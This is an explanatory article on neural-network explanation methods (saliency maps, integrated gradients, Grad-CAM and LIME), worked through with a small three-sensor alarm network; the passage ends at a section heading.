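# Saliency maps, LIME, Shapley values and probes as explanations of neural network predictions

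## What it means to explain one prediction, with a small example network

Saliency maps, LIME, Shapley values and probes are tools for studying why a trained neural network gives a particular output. The first three give each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, a number for its influence on a single prediction. A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train on the numbers inside the network to find out whether they contain information about some property of the input. Most of these tools date from the 2010s, although the Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper on game theory.

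Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. People need explanations because what it learns can be wrong in ways that ordinary testing misses. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, describe a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the category to predict, in both the training and validation data. A model that relied on the ID would pass its tests and then fail on new patients. This would be hard to notice from the predictions alone, but an explanation listing the influential features would include the patient ID.

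### Layers, scores and gradients

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's *activation* for that input. A very common function is the rectified linear unit, or *ReLU*, which outputs the larger of 0 and its input, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Without a nonlinear function between them, all the layers would amount to one weighted sum, and a reader could see the role of each input from its weight.

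In a classifier, the last layer has one unit for each class, and the *score* is the network's output for the class under study. Papers differ on which output they use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the raw output of the last layer, while Ribeiro and colleagues use the probability computed from it. This probability usually comes from the softmax function, which exponentiates the raw output for every class and divides each result by their total. The probability of "cat" can therefore rise because the raw output for "dog" has fallen, so an explanation of the probability may not match an explanation of the raw output for the same image.

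The *gradient* lists, for each feature, the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes by a very small amount. Take a single unit that computes ReLU(2a − b − 1). At a = 3 and b = 1, its output is 4. Raising a by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, and raising b by 0.01 lowers it by 0.01, so the gradient is (2, −1). At a = 0 and b = 1, the sum inside the ReLU is −2, so the output is 0. Small changes to a or b leave it at 0, so the gradient is (0, 0). The two gradients differ even though the weights are the same, because a gradient describes only how the output responds to small changes around one input.

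Training also uses gradients. The software repeatedly computes how the network's error changes with each *weight* and moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. To explain a prediction, it instead keeps the weights fixed and computes how the output changes with each *input*. One backward pass through the layers, known as backpropagation, gives the gradients for all the inputs at once. *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* (2018) argues that sensitivity suits neural networks partly because the libraries that train them already include the code for computing gradients.

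After training, the network's weights are fixed, and anyone with access can feed in an input and read the output. All four tools work on the network at this stage, an approach that *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) and many others call *post-hoc*. A probe has to be trained, but this changes only the probe's own weights. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, which take readings without influencing the model.

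### Four questions in one "why"

The question "Why did it predict this?" is ambiguous even for formulas much simpler than a neural network. Suppose a taxi fare is 4 euros plus 2 euros per kilometre and 0.50 euros per minute, so a trip of 3 kilometres and 40 minutes costs 30 euros. Why is the fare 30 euros?

One answer describes sensitivity. An extra kilometre would add 2 euros and an extra minute 0.50, so the fare responds more to a kilometre than to a minute. This comparison depends on the units, since an extra hour would add 30 euros. Another answer divides the fare into parts. A trip of no distance and no duration would cost 4 euros, and of the remaining 26, distance accounts for 6 and time for 20, so time contributes more than three times as much as distance. Both answers are correct. For a network that detects cars, Montavon and colleagues similarly distinguish what would make an image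 more or less of a car, which sensitivity describes, from what makes it a car.

The division needs a starting point, which here is the empty trip at 4 euros. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution as a list of contributions, one per feature, to the prediction at an input *relative to a baseline input*. They argue that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they always compare it, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without that cause. For an image, they suggest a black picture as the baseline. A different baseline can change how the same prediction is divided.

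"Why" can also be a question about how the model behaves in the neighbourhood of the input. This adds nothing for the taxi formula, since its rates are the same everywhere. But if the price dropped to 1 euro for every kilometre after the fourth, the rate at 3 kilometres would still be 2 euros, and a very small change in distance would not reveal the discount. A straight line fitted to fares for trips of 0 to 10 kilometres would rise by less than 2 euros per kilometre. The answer therefore depends on how wide a neighbourhood someone chooses. LIME works in this way, using a simple *surrogate* model that imitates the network near one input.

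All of these readings relate the output to the input features, and an *attribution*, a list with one number per feature, can answer each of them. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) separates explanations of a network's processing, which concern why a particular input leads to a particular output, from explanations of its representation, which concern what information the network contains. It compares the first to following a computer program as it runs and the second to examining the program's data structures. Probes explain representation. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a network that labels texts as positive or negative in sentiment. A researcher records its activations for many sentences and trains a probe to predict from them whether each word is a noun, a verb or some other part of speech. If the probe does well on new sentences,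 the activations carry information about grammar, even though the network was never given the task of naming parts of speech. This result doesn't show whether the network uses that information to judge sentiment.

A probe typically gives an accuracy over a whole set of labelled examples, for a particular layer and a property that the researcher chose in advance. Unlike an attribution, it doesn't assign shares of a prediction to features. An attribution, however, doesn't show how the network gets from input to output. Barez and colleagues note that input attribution can identify influential pixels without revealing how the model represents those pixels or uses them across its layers.

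"Why" can also mean other things. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes explaining why a model chose class A from explaining why it chose A over B. If a patch of fur raises the scores for "wolf" and "husky" equally, it supports "wolf" but doesn't help explain why the model chose "wolf" over "husky". An attribution can address that second question by explaining the difference between the two scores. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) lists attribution to training data alongside attribution to inputs and to concepts. None of the four tools traces a prediction back to training examples.

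### One prediction and the whole model

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) objected that existing methods mostly took an "ensemble view", ranking features by their usefulness across an entire dataset. They showed what such a ranking can hide by training a classifier to separate *Iris versicolor* from two other species in a classic dataset of 150 iris flowers. Petal size was the most important feature, which a ranking for the whole dataset could have shown. Explaining the prediction for each flower also showed that *Iris setosa* differed from *versicolor* because its petals were smaller, and *Iris virginica* because its petals were larger. These opposite effects would offset each other in an average over all the flowers.

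The reverse mistake is to read one explanation as a description of the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that features with great weight near one input may have little weight overall. They also distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it, and for the latter they propose showing people explanations of several representative predictions. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes another approach, which clusters large numbers of heatmaps to find the distinct strategies a model follows, including ones that reach the right answer for a bad reason. Both approaches combine explanations of single predictions. Probing instead starts with a pattern across many inputs, although a trained probe can also be applied to any one of them.

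### What each tool needs from the network

Tools also differ in the access they require. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, part of a textbook, reserves *model-agnostic* for tools that work on any machine-learning model without access to its weights or structure. These tools usually rely on pairs of inputs and outputs. LIME is model-agnostic, and so is the basic calculation of Shapley values. Gradients and probes normally require access to the network's internals.

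| Tool | Question it addresses | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | How strongly does the score respond to each feature? | The network's weights, for an efficient backward pass |
| LIME | How does the model behave near this input? | Outputs for variations on the input |
| Shapley values | How much of the score belongs to each feature? | Outputs for inputs that lack some features; some faster versions also use the model's internals |
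| Probe | What information do the activations hold? | Activations, and a set of examples with labels for the property |

The boundary is partly a matter of computation. A user who can only query a model can still estimate its gradient by slightly changing one feature at a time and noting the new score. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the estimate takes about that many queries, whereas a single backward pass would be enough. Activations can't be recovered through queries at all, because two networks can give identical outputs for every possible input and still be quite different inside. Sundararajan and colleagues call such networks functionally equivalent and hold that an attribution should be the same for both. A probe's results can differ between them because it reads the activations.

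### The three-input network

With most networks, we cannot check an explanation against the truth because nobody knows the truth. Gilpin and colleagues point out that the full list of a network's parameters and operations is always a perfectly accurate explanation. For ResNet, a widely used image classifier, that list contains about 50 million parameters and 10 billion arithmetic operations per image, too many for anyone to learn anything by reading it. Shorter explanations are readable but may be wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that when one looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the network or the explanation method is at fault. An explanation's *faithfulness* is the degree to which it reflects how the network actually produces its output. Faithfulness is easy to judge when the network is small enough to read in full.

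Consider an alarm with sensors for smoke (x1), heat (x2) and light (x3). Each reading runs from 0, for nothing detected, to 1, for a full signal. The network has two hidden units, h1 and h2, and one output, f, which is the score:

- h1 = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x3)
- f = 1 − h1

A score of 1 means the alarm sounds at full strength, and 0 means it is silent. The unit h1 is a "no danger" signal that equals 1 when there is no smoke or heat and falls to 0 as they build up. The output is 1 minus h1. The unit h2 has zero weight in the output, so it does not appear in the formula for f.

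The prediction to explain is the one at (1, 1, 1), with all three sensors at full signal. There the sum inside h1 is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so h1 = 0 and f = 1 − 0 = 1. At (0, 0, 0), the natural choice of baseline, the sum is 1, so h1 = 1 and f = 1 − 1 = 0. The score thus rises by 1 between the baseline and the input. The following values hold whatever the light reading:

| Smoke (x1) | Heat (x2) | h1 | Score f |
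|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For sensors that are fully on or fully off, this is the logical rule "smoke or heat". For readings in between, the score is the sum of the two, capped at 1. Smoke at 0.3 and heat at 0.2 give a score of 0.5, and two readings of 0.5 give a score of 1. The smoke-and-heat half of the network follows an example from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017). *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* uses a two-input network of this type to illustrate *saturation*, in which the inputs have already pushed the output to its limit. The alarm is saturated at (1, 1, 1). Removing either smoke or heat would leave the score at 1, because the other is enough on its own, so the alarm stops only if both are removed.

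Light has no effect on the score at any setting of the other sensors, but the hidden layer holds an exact copy of the light reading. Since x3 is never negative, the ReLU passes it through unchanged, so a light reading of 0.7 gives h2 = 0.7. Deleting h2 would not change any output of the alarm.

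## Saliency maps: how strongly the output reacts to each input

A saliency map is usually a heatmap over an image that marks the pixels to which a network's score responds most strongly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the basic version for deep image classifiers, which takes the gradient of the score and turns it into a picture in two steps.

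### From a linear model to a deep network

Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear model, in which the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The weights of such a model already show how sensitive its output is to each pixel, as the rates per kilometre and per minute did for the taxi fare.

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel. Near one particular image x⁰, however, a linear model can stand in for it. This is the first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces a curve by its tangent:

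S(x) ≈ S(x⁰) + g₁(x₁ − x₁⁰) + g₂(x₂ − x₂⁰) + …

Here g is the gradient at x⁰, and its entries serve as the weights. In a ReLU network, the approximation is exact until a change in the input switches a unit on or off.

One backward pass gives this gradient, which has three numbers for each pixel of a colour image, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues use the largest absolute value of the three as the pixel's saliency, so a pixel with gradients of 0.2 for red, −0.7 for green and 0.1 for blue gets a saliency of 0.7. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most.

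Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the effect. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give a reason to discard it. Brightening a dark ball on a bright background lowers the score for "ball", while brightening a white ball on a dark background raises it, yet the ball matters in both images. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in their dataset. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, object that absolute values hide evidence against the class.

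Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps by using them to locate objects in the ILSVRC-2013 image-recognition competition. They had trained their network on labels that named the object in each image, without boxes showing its position. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as samples of the background. Because a map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object, they used a segmentation algorithm to outline the whole object from these colours. The method had a top-5 error of 46.4%, meaning that in 46.4% of images none of its five guesses was right. The winning entry, which was trained on boxes, had an error of 29.9%, but the group's own box-trained entry from the year before had an error of 50.0%. A classifier's gradients therefore contain information about where objects are. The test doesn't establish that the network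 relied on those pixels, because a network could also recognise a boat from the water around it.

### Saturation

At (1, 1, 1), the prediction we want to explain, the gradient of the three-input network is (0, 0, 0). The sum inside h1 is −1, so its ReLU is off and the gradient for smoke and heat is zero. Light cannot affect the output because h2 has zero weight. A saliency map would therefore be blank, and would not distinguish the two sensors that caused the alarm from the one that the network ignores.

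The calculation is correct, since a very small change in any reading leaves the score at 1. But it measures how sensitive the score is to each reading, which doesn't show what set off the alarm. At (0.3, 0.2, 0.7), where the alarm isn't saturated, the gradient is (1, 1, 0), which does identify the right sensors. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that removing features one at a time fails in the same way, because the alarm still sounds when only smoke or only heat is removed.

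Saturation can also come from the choice of output. A softmax probability p changes with its own raw output at a rate of p(1 − p). When p is 0.999, this rate is about 0.001, so the gradient of the probability can be tiny for every pixel when the network is most confident.

### Gradient times input and SmoothGrad

A simple modification multiplies each gradient by the value of the feature:

aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

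*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes multiplying each input by its gradient as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The multiplication turns each rate of change into a contribution to the output. At (0.3, 0.2, 0.7) the alarm's attribution becomes (0.3, 0.2, 0), which adds up to the score of 0.5. At (1, 1, 1) it is still (0, 0, 0), because all three gradients are zero.

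The contributions also don't always add up to the score. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) give the example of a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99, the contribution of x is 0. At x = 10.01, the gradient is 1, so the contribution jumps to 10.01, although the output is only 0.01.

Multiplying the gradient by the input also makes maps look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of this sharpness may come from the image itself. An edge between black and white in the image produces an edge in the map even where the gradient has none.

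Their own method, SmoothGrad, deals with a different defect. Gradient maps tend to be speckled with isolated bright pixels. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image by an amount too small for a person to see and found that the gradient at a single pixel fluctuated strongly along the way, although the network classified every version correctly. They conjecture that much of the speckle reflects such fluctuations, and so they average the maps M of many noisy copies of the image:

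SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + noise₁) + … + M(x + noiseₙ)]

*SmoothGrad* (2017), which averages the gradient maps of noisy copies of an image, recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and reports little improvement beyond 50 copies. Judged by eye on 200 randomly chosen images, the averaged maps looked consistently more coherent than plain gradients, but a more coherent map isn't necessarily more faithful. *AdaptGrad* (2024) notes that the noise pushes some pixels outside the range of valid values, which introduces error.

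SmoothGrad fixes saturation only if the noise is large enough to move some copies of the input out of the flat region. For the alarm at (1, 1, 1), with noise at the 20% level, the combined smoke and heat reading would fall below 1 in only about one copy in 5,000. With 50 copies, the average gradient would almost certainly be zero.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, collects gradients all the way from a baseline to the input. The input moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to its actual value x. For each feature, the method averages the gradient along this line and multiplies it by the feature's total change:

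IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α is the fraction of the path covered so far. On the way from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), all three of the alarm's sensors read α, and the sum inside h1 is 1 − 2α, which is positive until the halfway point. The gradient for smoke is therefore 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, with an average of 1/2. Smoke changes by 1 in total, so its attribution is 1/2. Heat also gets 1/2, and light gets 0 because light's gradient is 0 throughout. The attributions (1/2, 1/2, 0) sum to 1, the full difference between the two scores.

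Integrated gradients always have this property, called *completeness*, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total rise. Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, so comparing the sum of the attributions with the total rise is a check on the computation. With ten equal steps, the gradient for the alarm is 1 at only four of the points (α = 0.1 to 0.4), so smoke and heat get 0.4 each and the sum is 0.8. With a hundred steps, the sum is 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, although a translation network needed up to 1,000.

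Completeness alone doesn't settle the attribution. The lists (1, 0, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) also sum to 1. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, put it, there are many unknowns and only one prediction, so infinitely many solutions exist. Sundararajan and colleagues narrow the choice with further axioms:

- *Sensitivity*: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. Plain gradients violate this through saturation.
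- *Dummy*: a feature that never affects the score gets zero. This excludes (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for the alarm.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- *Linearity*: if a network's score is a weighted sum of two other networks' scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- *Symmetry*: two features that are interchangeable in the function, and have equal values in both the input and the baseline, get equal attributions. This excludes (1, 0, 0).

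Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem on cost sharing shows that only methods that integrate gradients along a path always satisfy completeness, dummy, implementation invariance and linearity. The path need not be straight, and different paths can assign credit differently. If smoke rises to 1 before heat begins to rise, smoke gets all the credit, and if the order is reversed, heat gets it all. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always respects symmetry. They acknowledge that averages over several paths, such as Shapley values, can also satisfy all the axioms. The axioms are a reason to prefer integrated gradients to plain gradients, but they don't make integrated gradients the only acceptable attribution method. Wang and colleagues caution that a method can satisfy the axioms without producing a useful explanation.

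DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al., 2017) needs only one backward pass. At each ReLU, it replaces the gradient with the change in the unit's output between baseline and input, divided by the change in the sum inside the unit. In the alarm, this sum falls from 1 to −1 while h1 falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 1/2 and the attribution is again (1/2, 1/2, 0). DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance, but Ancona and colleagues found that its results were usually close to those of integrated gradients, except in networks that multiply signals together.

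### The choice of baseline

Suppose the alarm hangs in a warm kitchen where the heat sensor normally reads 0.5. With (0, 0.5, 0) as the baseline, the starting score is 0.5, and the alarm saturates a third of the way along the path. Smoke changes by 1 and gets 1/3, while heat changes by only 0.5 and gets 1/6. Smoke now gets twice as much credit as heat, although the network and the input are the same. Both results are valid, because the earlier one explains the difference from an empty room and this one explains the difference from an ordinary day in the kitchen.

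If the baseline for an image is black, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. When a classifier recognises a black ball on a white background, the ball gets zero attribution, however much the network relies on it. By completeness, all of the attribution then goes to the white background. With a white baseline, the background would get zero attribution instead.

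Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. They say a black image and an image of random noise meet these conditions equally well, though black may give cleaner edges. Sarpong and Commey list other common choices, including the average of the data, samples from the training set and a blurred copy of the image. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues shuffle the sequence several times and average the results. Every tool that compares an input with a version lacking some features needs a way to represent the missing features.

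### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. An ordinary backward pass blocks the signal at a ReLU whose input was negative on the forward pass. An older method, the deconvolutional network, instead blocks any signal that is itself negative. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) combines the two rules:

| Input to the ReLU | Signal arriving from above | Ordinary gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
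|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation is meant to drop signals from units that lower the score. Its maps are crisp, but they no longer show a true gradient, as the paper notes. In the alarm, smoke raises the score by suppressing the "no danger" unit h1, which has a negative weight in the output. The signal arriving at h1 is therefore always −1, and the method always discards it. The map is blank even at (0.3, 0.2, 0.7), where the ordinary gradient works.

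Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found another weakness. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the guided maps for the two classes were nearly identical. (The method also failed a randomisation test, which checks whether a map depends on what the network has learned.) Their alternative stops the backward pass partway, at the last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer applies a set of pattern detectors at every position in the image, and the activations of one detector form a grid called a feature map. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map Aᵏ, which has Z positions, to get a weight for it, and then adds up the weighted maps:

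αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose one feature map responds to stripes and has a weight of 2 for "tiger cat", while another responds to floppy ears and has a weight of −1. Where their activations are 3 and 1, the weighted sum is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Where they are 0 and 4, the sum is −4, which the ReLU sets to 0 because positions with negative sums probably belong to other classes.

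In a localisation test on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, the first guess was wrong for 56.5% of images with Grad-CAM and 61.1% with Simonyan and colleagues' maps. Grad-CAM's resolution is low because the network's last convolutional layer has only 14 by 14 positions, so a map can show that the cat matters for "tiger cat" without showing whether the stripes do. Multiplying the map by a guided backpropagation map restores the fine detail, but the result also misses negative signals, as guided backpropagation does.

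### What a map shows

Knowing which inputs the score is sensitive to can be enough to find a fault in a network. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, and found that it treated the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms got identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours, which led the researchers to a flaw in how the network combined information about atoms and bonds.

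The location of the highlighted pixels often doesn't show which feature of the image mattered. *Saliency Maps*, a textbook chapter, compares three methods on a photograph of ramen that VGG-16 correctly labelled "soup bowl". The SmoothGrad map highlighted some ingredients, such as the eggs, and the area around the chopsticks. Grad-CAM highlighted the egg and the upper part of the bowl. Even if both maps are right about the egg, they don't show whether its colour, outline or texture mattered, or whether it mattered only in combination with the bowl.

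A second alarm, which sounds only when smoke *and* heat are present, has the score ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). On the path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), its gradient for smoke is 0 on the first half and 1 on the second, which averages to 1/2. Integrated gradients therefore gives it the same attribution as the first alarm, (1/2, 1/2, 0), although removing the smoke would silence the second alarm and leave the first at full strength. Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of this for the methods they study, including gradient times input, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. Unless the model behaves linearly, the attributions will incorrectly predict the effect of removing at least one group of features.

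### Gradients in language models

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each by an *embedding*, a long list of numbers. The gradient has an entry for every number in every embedding, so saliency methods combine each token's entries into a single score, as they do with a pixel's colour channels. One option is the length of the token's gradient vector. Another is gradient times input, which multiplies each entry by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the results.

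The user must also decide which output to explain, because the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) score input tokens by their influence on one particular next word, on the whole probability distribution, or on the model's confidence. Each option needs one backward pass. With the first, they found that a small LLaMA model's prediction of "liberal" for a person depended on the word "Columbia" in the prompt, and its prediction of "conservative" on "the South". The second suits translation, where several wordings may be equally good and explaining just one would be arbitrary. In token-removal tests across six models and two datasets, explaining the distribution or the confidence did better than established gradient methods in 10 of 12 cases.

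A generated answer consists of many predictions, one for each new token. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, note that noise can accumulate when an attribution covers all of them. Their method, Grad-ELLM, adapts the idea of Grad-CAM to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Transformers combine information from different tokens through *attention* layers, which compute a weight for each token. For each prediction, Grad-ELLM combines these weights with gradients taken at the attention layers.

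Integrated gradients also need a baseline for text. Sundararajan and colleagues used all-zero embeddings, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* disputes this for models that generate text one token at a time, because they never learned to treat a zero embedding as missing information. That paper's model was trained to fill in masked tokens, so the embedding of its mask token, which appeared constantly in training, can serve as the baseline. Most widely used language models have no equivalent embedding.

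Pramanik and Bastian (2026) argue in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that the linear approximation is inadequate for text generators. They add second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes, and mask tokens to measure how much information the output loses. Second derivatives alone would not help with the alarm, because its score is completely flat around (1, 1, 1).

How well the simpler methods work on language models depends heavily on the task. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) scored them by masking tokens in prompts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where a higher score means a more faithful attribution. On reading comprehension, gradient times input scored 29.15 and the plain gradient scored −3.27. On factual recall, the plain gradient scored slightly higher, 10.80 to 8.69. Both scored close to zero on film review sentiment.

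## LIME: a simple model fitted around one prediction

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, runs a model on many altered copies of one input and fits a simple formula to the scores. The weights in that formula are the explanation. Unlike a gradient, LIME tests large changes by removing whole features, often several at once. For the three-input alarm, some copies therefore lack both smoke and heat and score 0.

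### How LIME works

Ribeiro and colleagues first describe the input in parts a person can recognise. A text classifier may work on embeddings and an image network on three numbers per pixel, but the explanation refers to words, or to patches of similar neighbouring pixels called superpixels. A list of ones and zeros, the *mask*, records which parts are present, and the original input has a mask of all ones. For a table, the usual software divides each column into ranges, and a 1 means that the value stays in its original range. The explanation may then be that the prediction depends on whether a feature lies between 1.5 and 7.8, an example from *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020).

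LIME then draws masks at random. For each one it builds the matching input, by deleting words or greying out patches, and records the model's score. Copies closer to the original count for more:

π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

D is the distance between the copy z and the original, and σ is the *kernel width*, which sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. The weight is 0.37 at a distance of σ and 0.02 at 2σ.

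The last step chooses the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

f(z) is the model's score for a copy, and g(z′) is the surrogate's estimate from the copy's mask z′. L is the sum of the surrogate's squared errors, with more weight on copies near the original. Ω penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any surrogate with more than K nonzero weights, which limits the explanation to K words or patches. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so they select features with Lasso, a regression method that pushes weak weights to zero, and then refit their weights by ordinary least squares.

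In one example from the LIME paper, Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" the highest probability, 0.32, for a picture containing an acoustic guitar and a Labrador. The patches with the largest positive weights for that class included the guitar's fretboard, which makes the error understandable. The explanation took about ten minutes in 2016, because the network had to process every altered copy of the picture. Explaining a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, with 5,000 altered copies, took under three seconds on a laptop.

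### The alarm

Three sensors give only eight masks, so we can use them all. Removing a sensor means setting its reading to 0. Each removal multiplies a copy's weight by w, a number between 0 and 1. This is the formula above with D² equal to the number of removed sensors and w = exp(−1/σ²), so a narrow kernel gives a small w. We use no sparsity penalty.

| Sensors left on | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
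| Smoke, heat, light | 1 | 1 |
| Smoke, heat | 1 | w |
| Smoke, light | 1 | w |
| Heat, light | 1 | w |
| Smoke | 1 | w² |
| Heat | 1 | w² |
| Light | 0 | w² |
| None | 0 | w³ |

Because these weights treat the three sensors independently, the fitted coefficient for smoke is the weighted average score of the copies with smoke minus that of the copies without it. The score is always 1 with smoke. Among the copies without smoke, it is 0 only when heat is also missing, and those copies make up w/(1 + w) of the group's weight, so the average is 1/(1 + w). The coefficient for smoke is therefore 1 − 1/(1 + w) = w/(1 + w). Heat has the same coefficient, and light has 0 because the averages with and without light are equal.

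With w = 1, all copies count equally and smoke and heat get 0.5 each, as they did from integrated gradients. With w = 0.25, they get 0.2 each. As w approaches 0, so do the coefficients, and the explanation becomes as blank as the gradient. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe the same effect for tabular data in *Explaining the Explainer*. If the kernel is too narrow, only copies with the original mask count, and the surrogate is a constant. The network and the prediction are the same in all three cases, so the coefficients differ only because "local" is defined differently.

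A narrower kernel can also reveal a difference between the two alarms. The second alarm needs both smoke and heat, and its coefficients are 1/(1 + w). At w = 1 they are 0.5, the same as the first alarm's. At w = 0.25 they are 0.8, against 0.2 for the first alarm, which correctly reflects that losing one sensor matters much more for the second.

These results assume a surrogate with a constant term. The formula in the 2016 paper has none, but the software fits one, as *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes. Without the constant, the weight of light would be 0.125 at w = 1, because it would have to make up part of the missing constant.

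### Evidence that LIME finds the right features

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose workings they knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative, and limited each model to at most ten words for any one review. LIME's lists of ten words included, on average, more than 90% of the words the models used, for both types of model and both sets of reviews. A procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often didn't change the prediction. The test didn't check the weights LIME gave to the words, and a model that uses so few words per review is far simpler than most neural networks.

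Mathematical analysis also supports LIME on simple models. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that, with enough samples, LIME gives large coefficients to the words that decide the output of simple decision trees. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows that a feature the model never uses gets a coefficient of 0, apart from sampling noise, as light does in the alarm example.

Ribeiro and colleagues also name two limits. First, the chosen parts may be unable to express what the model does. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photos "retro", no set of patches can explain that label, because the tone is a property of the whole picture. Second, if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear formula. They suggest estimating the surrogate's fit on the altered copies and showing this estimate to the user.

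### Choosing the kernel width

LIME's default settings for text are not very local. The software chooses uniformly at random how many distinct words to delete, so about half of the copies lose at least half of their vocabulary. A copy that has lost exactly half still has a weight of 0.50 at the default width of 0.25, according to Mardaoui and Garreau's formula. They know of no principled way to choose the width, and in one of their examples the coefficient of the word "came" is negative at a width of 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

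On tabular data, LIME can give a coefficient of zero to a feature that affects the output. Garreau and von Luxburg applied a close variant of LIME to the formula 10x1 − 10x2, plus eight features with no effect. At a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two features have equally steep effects. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient was zero. The surrogate only compares values inside the original range with values outside it. Values above the range move the output in one direction and values below it in the other, and at certain widths these effects cancel.

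A neighbourhood can also be too wide. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) consider a model that uses features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is negative, and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. For an input where feature 6 is negative, small changes to features 3 and 4 don't affect the output. LIME can still give those features weight, because feature 6 is positive in some of its samples. This model needs a narrow neighbourhood, but the alarm needs one wide enough to include copies without smoke or heat, so no single width suits both. Sarpong and Commey accordingly treat locality as a modelling assumption about which altered inputs should represent nearby ones.

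### Different answers from repeated runs

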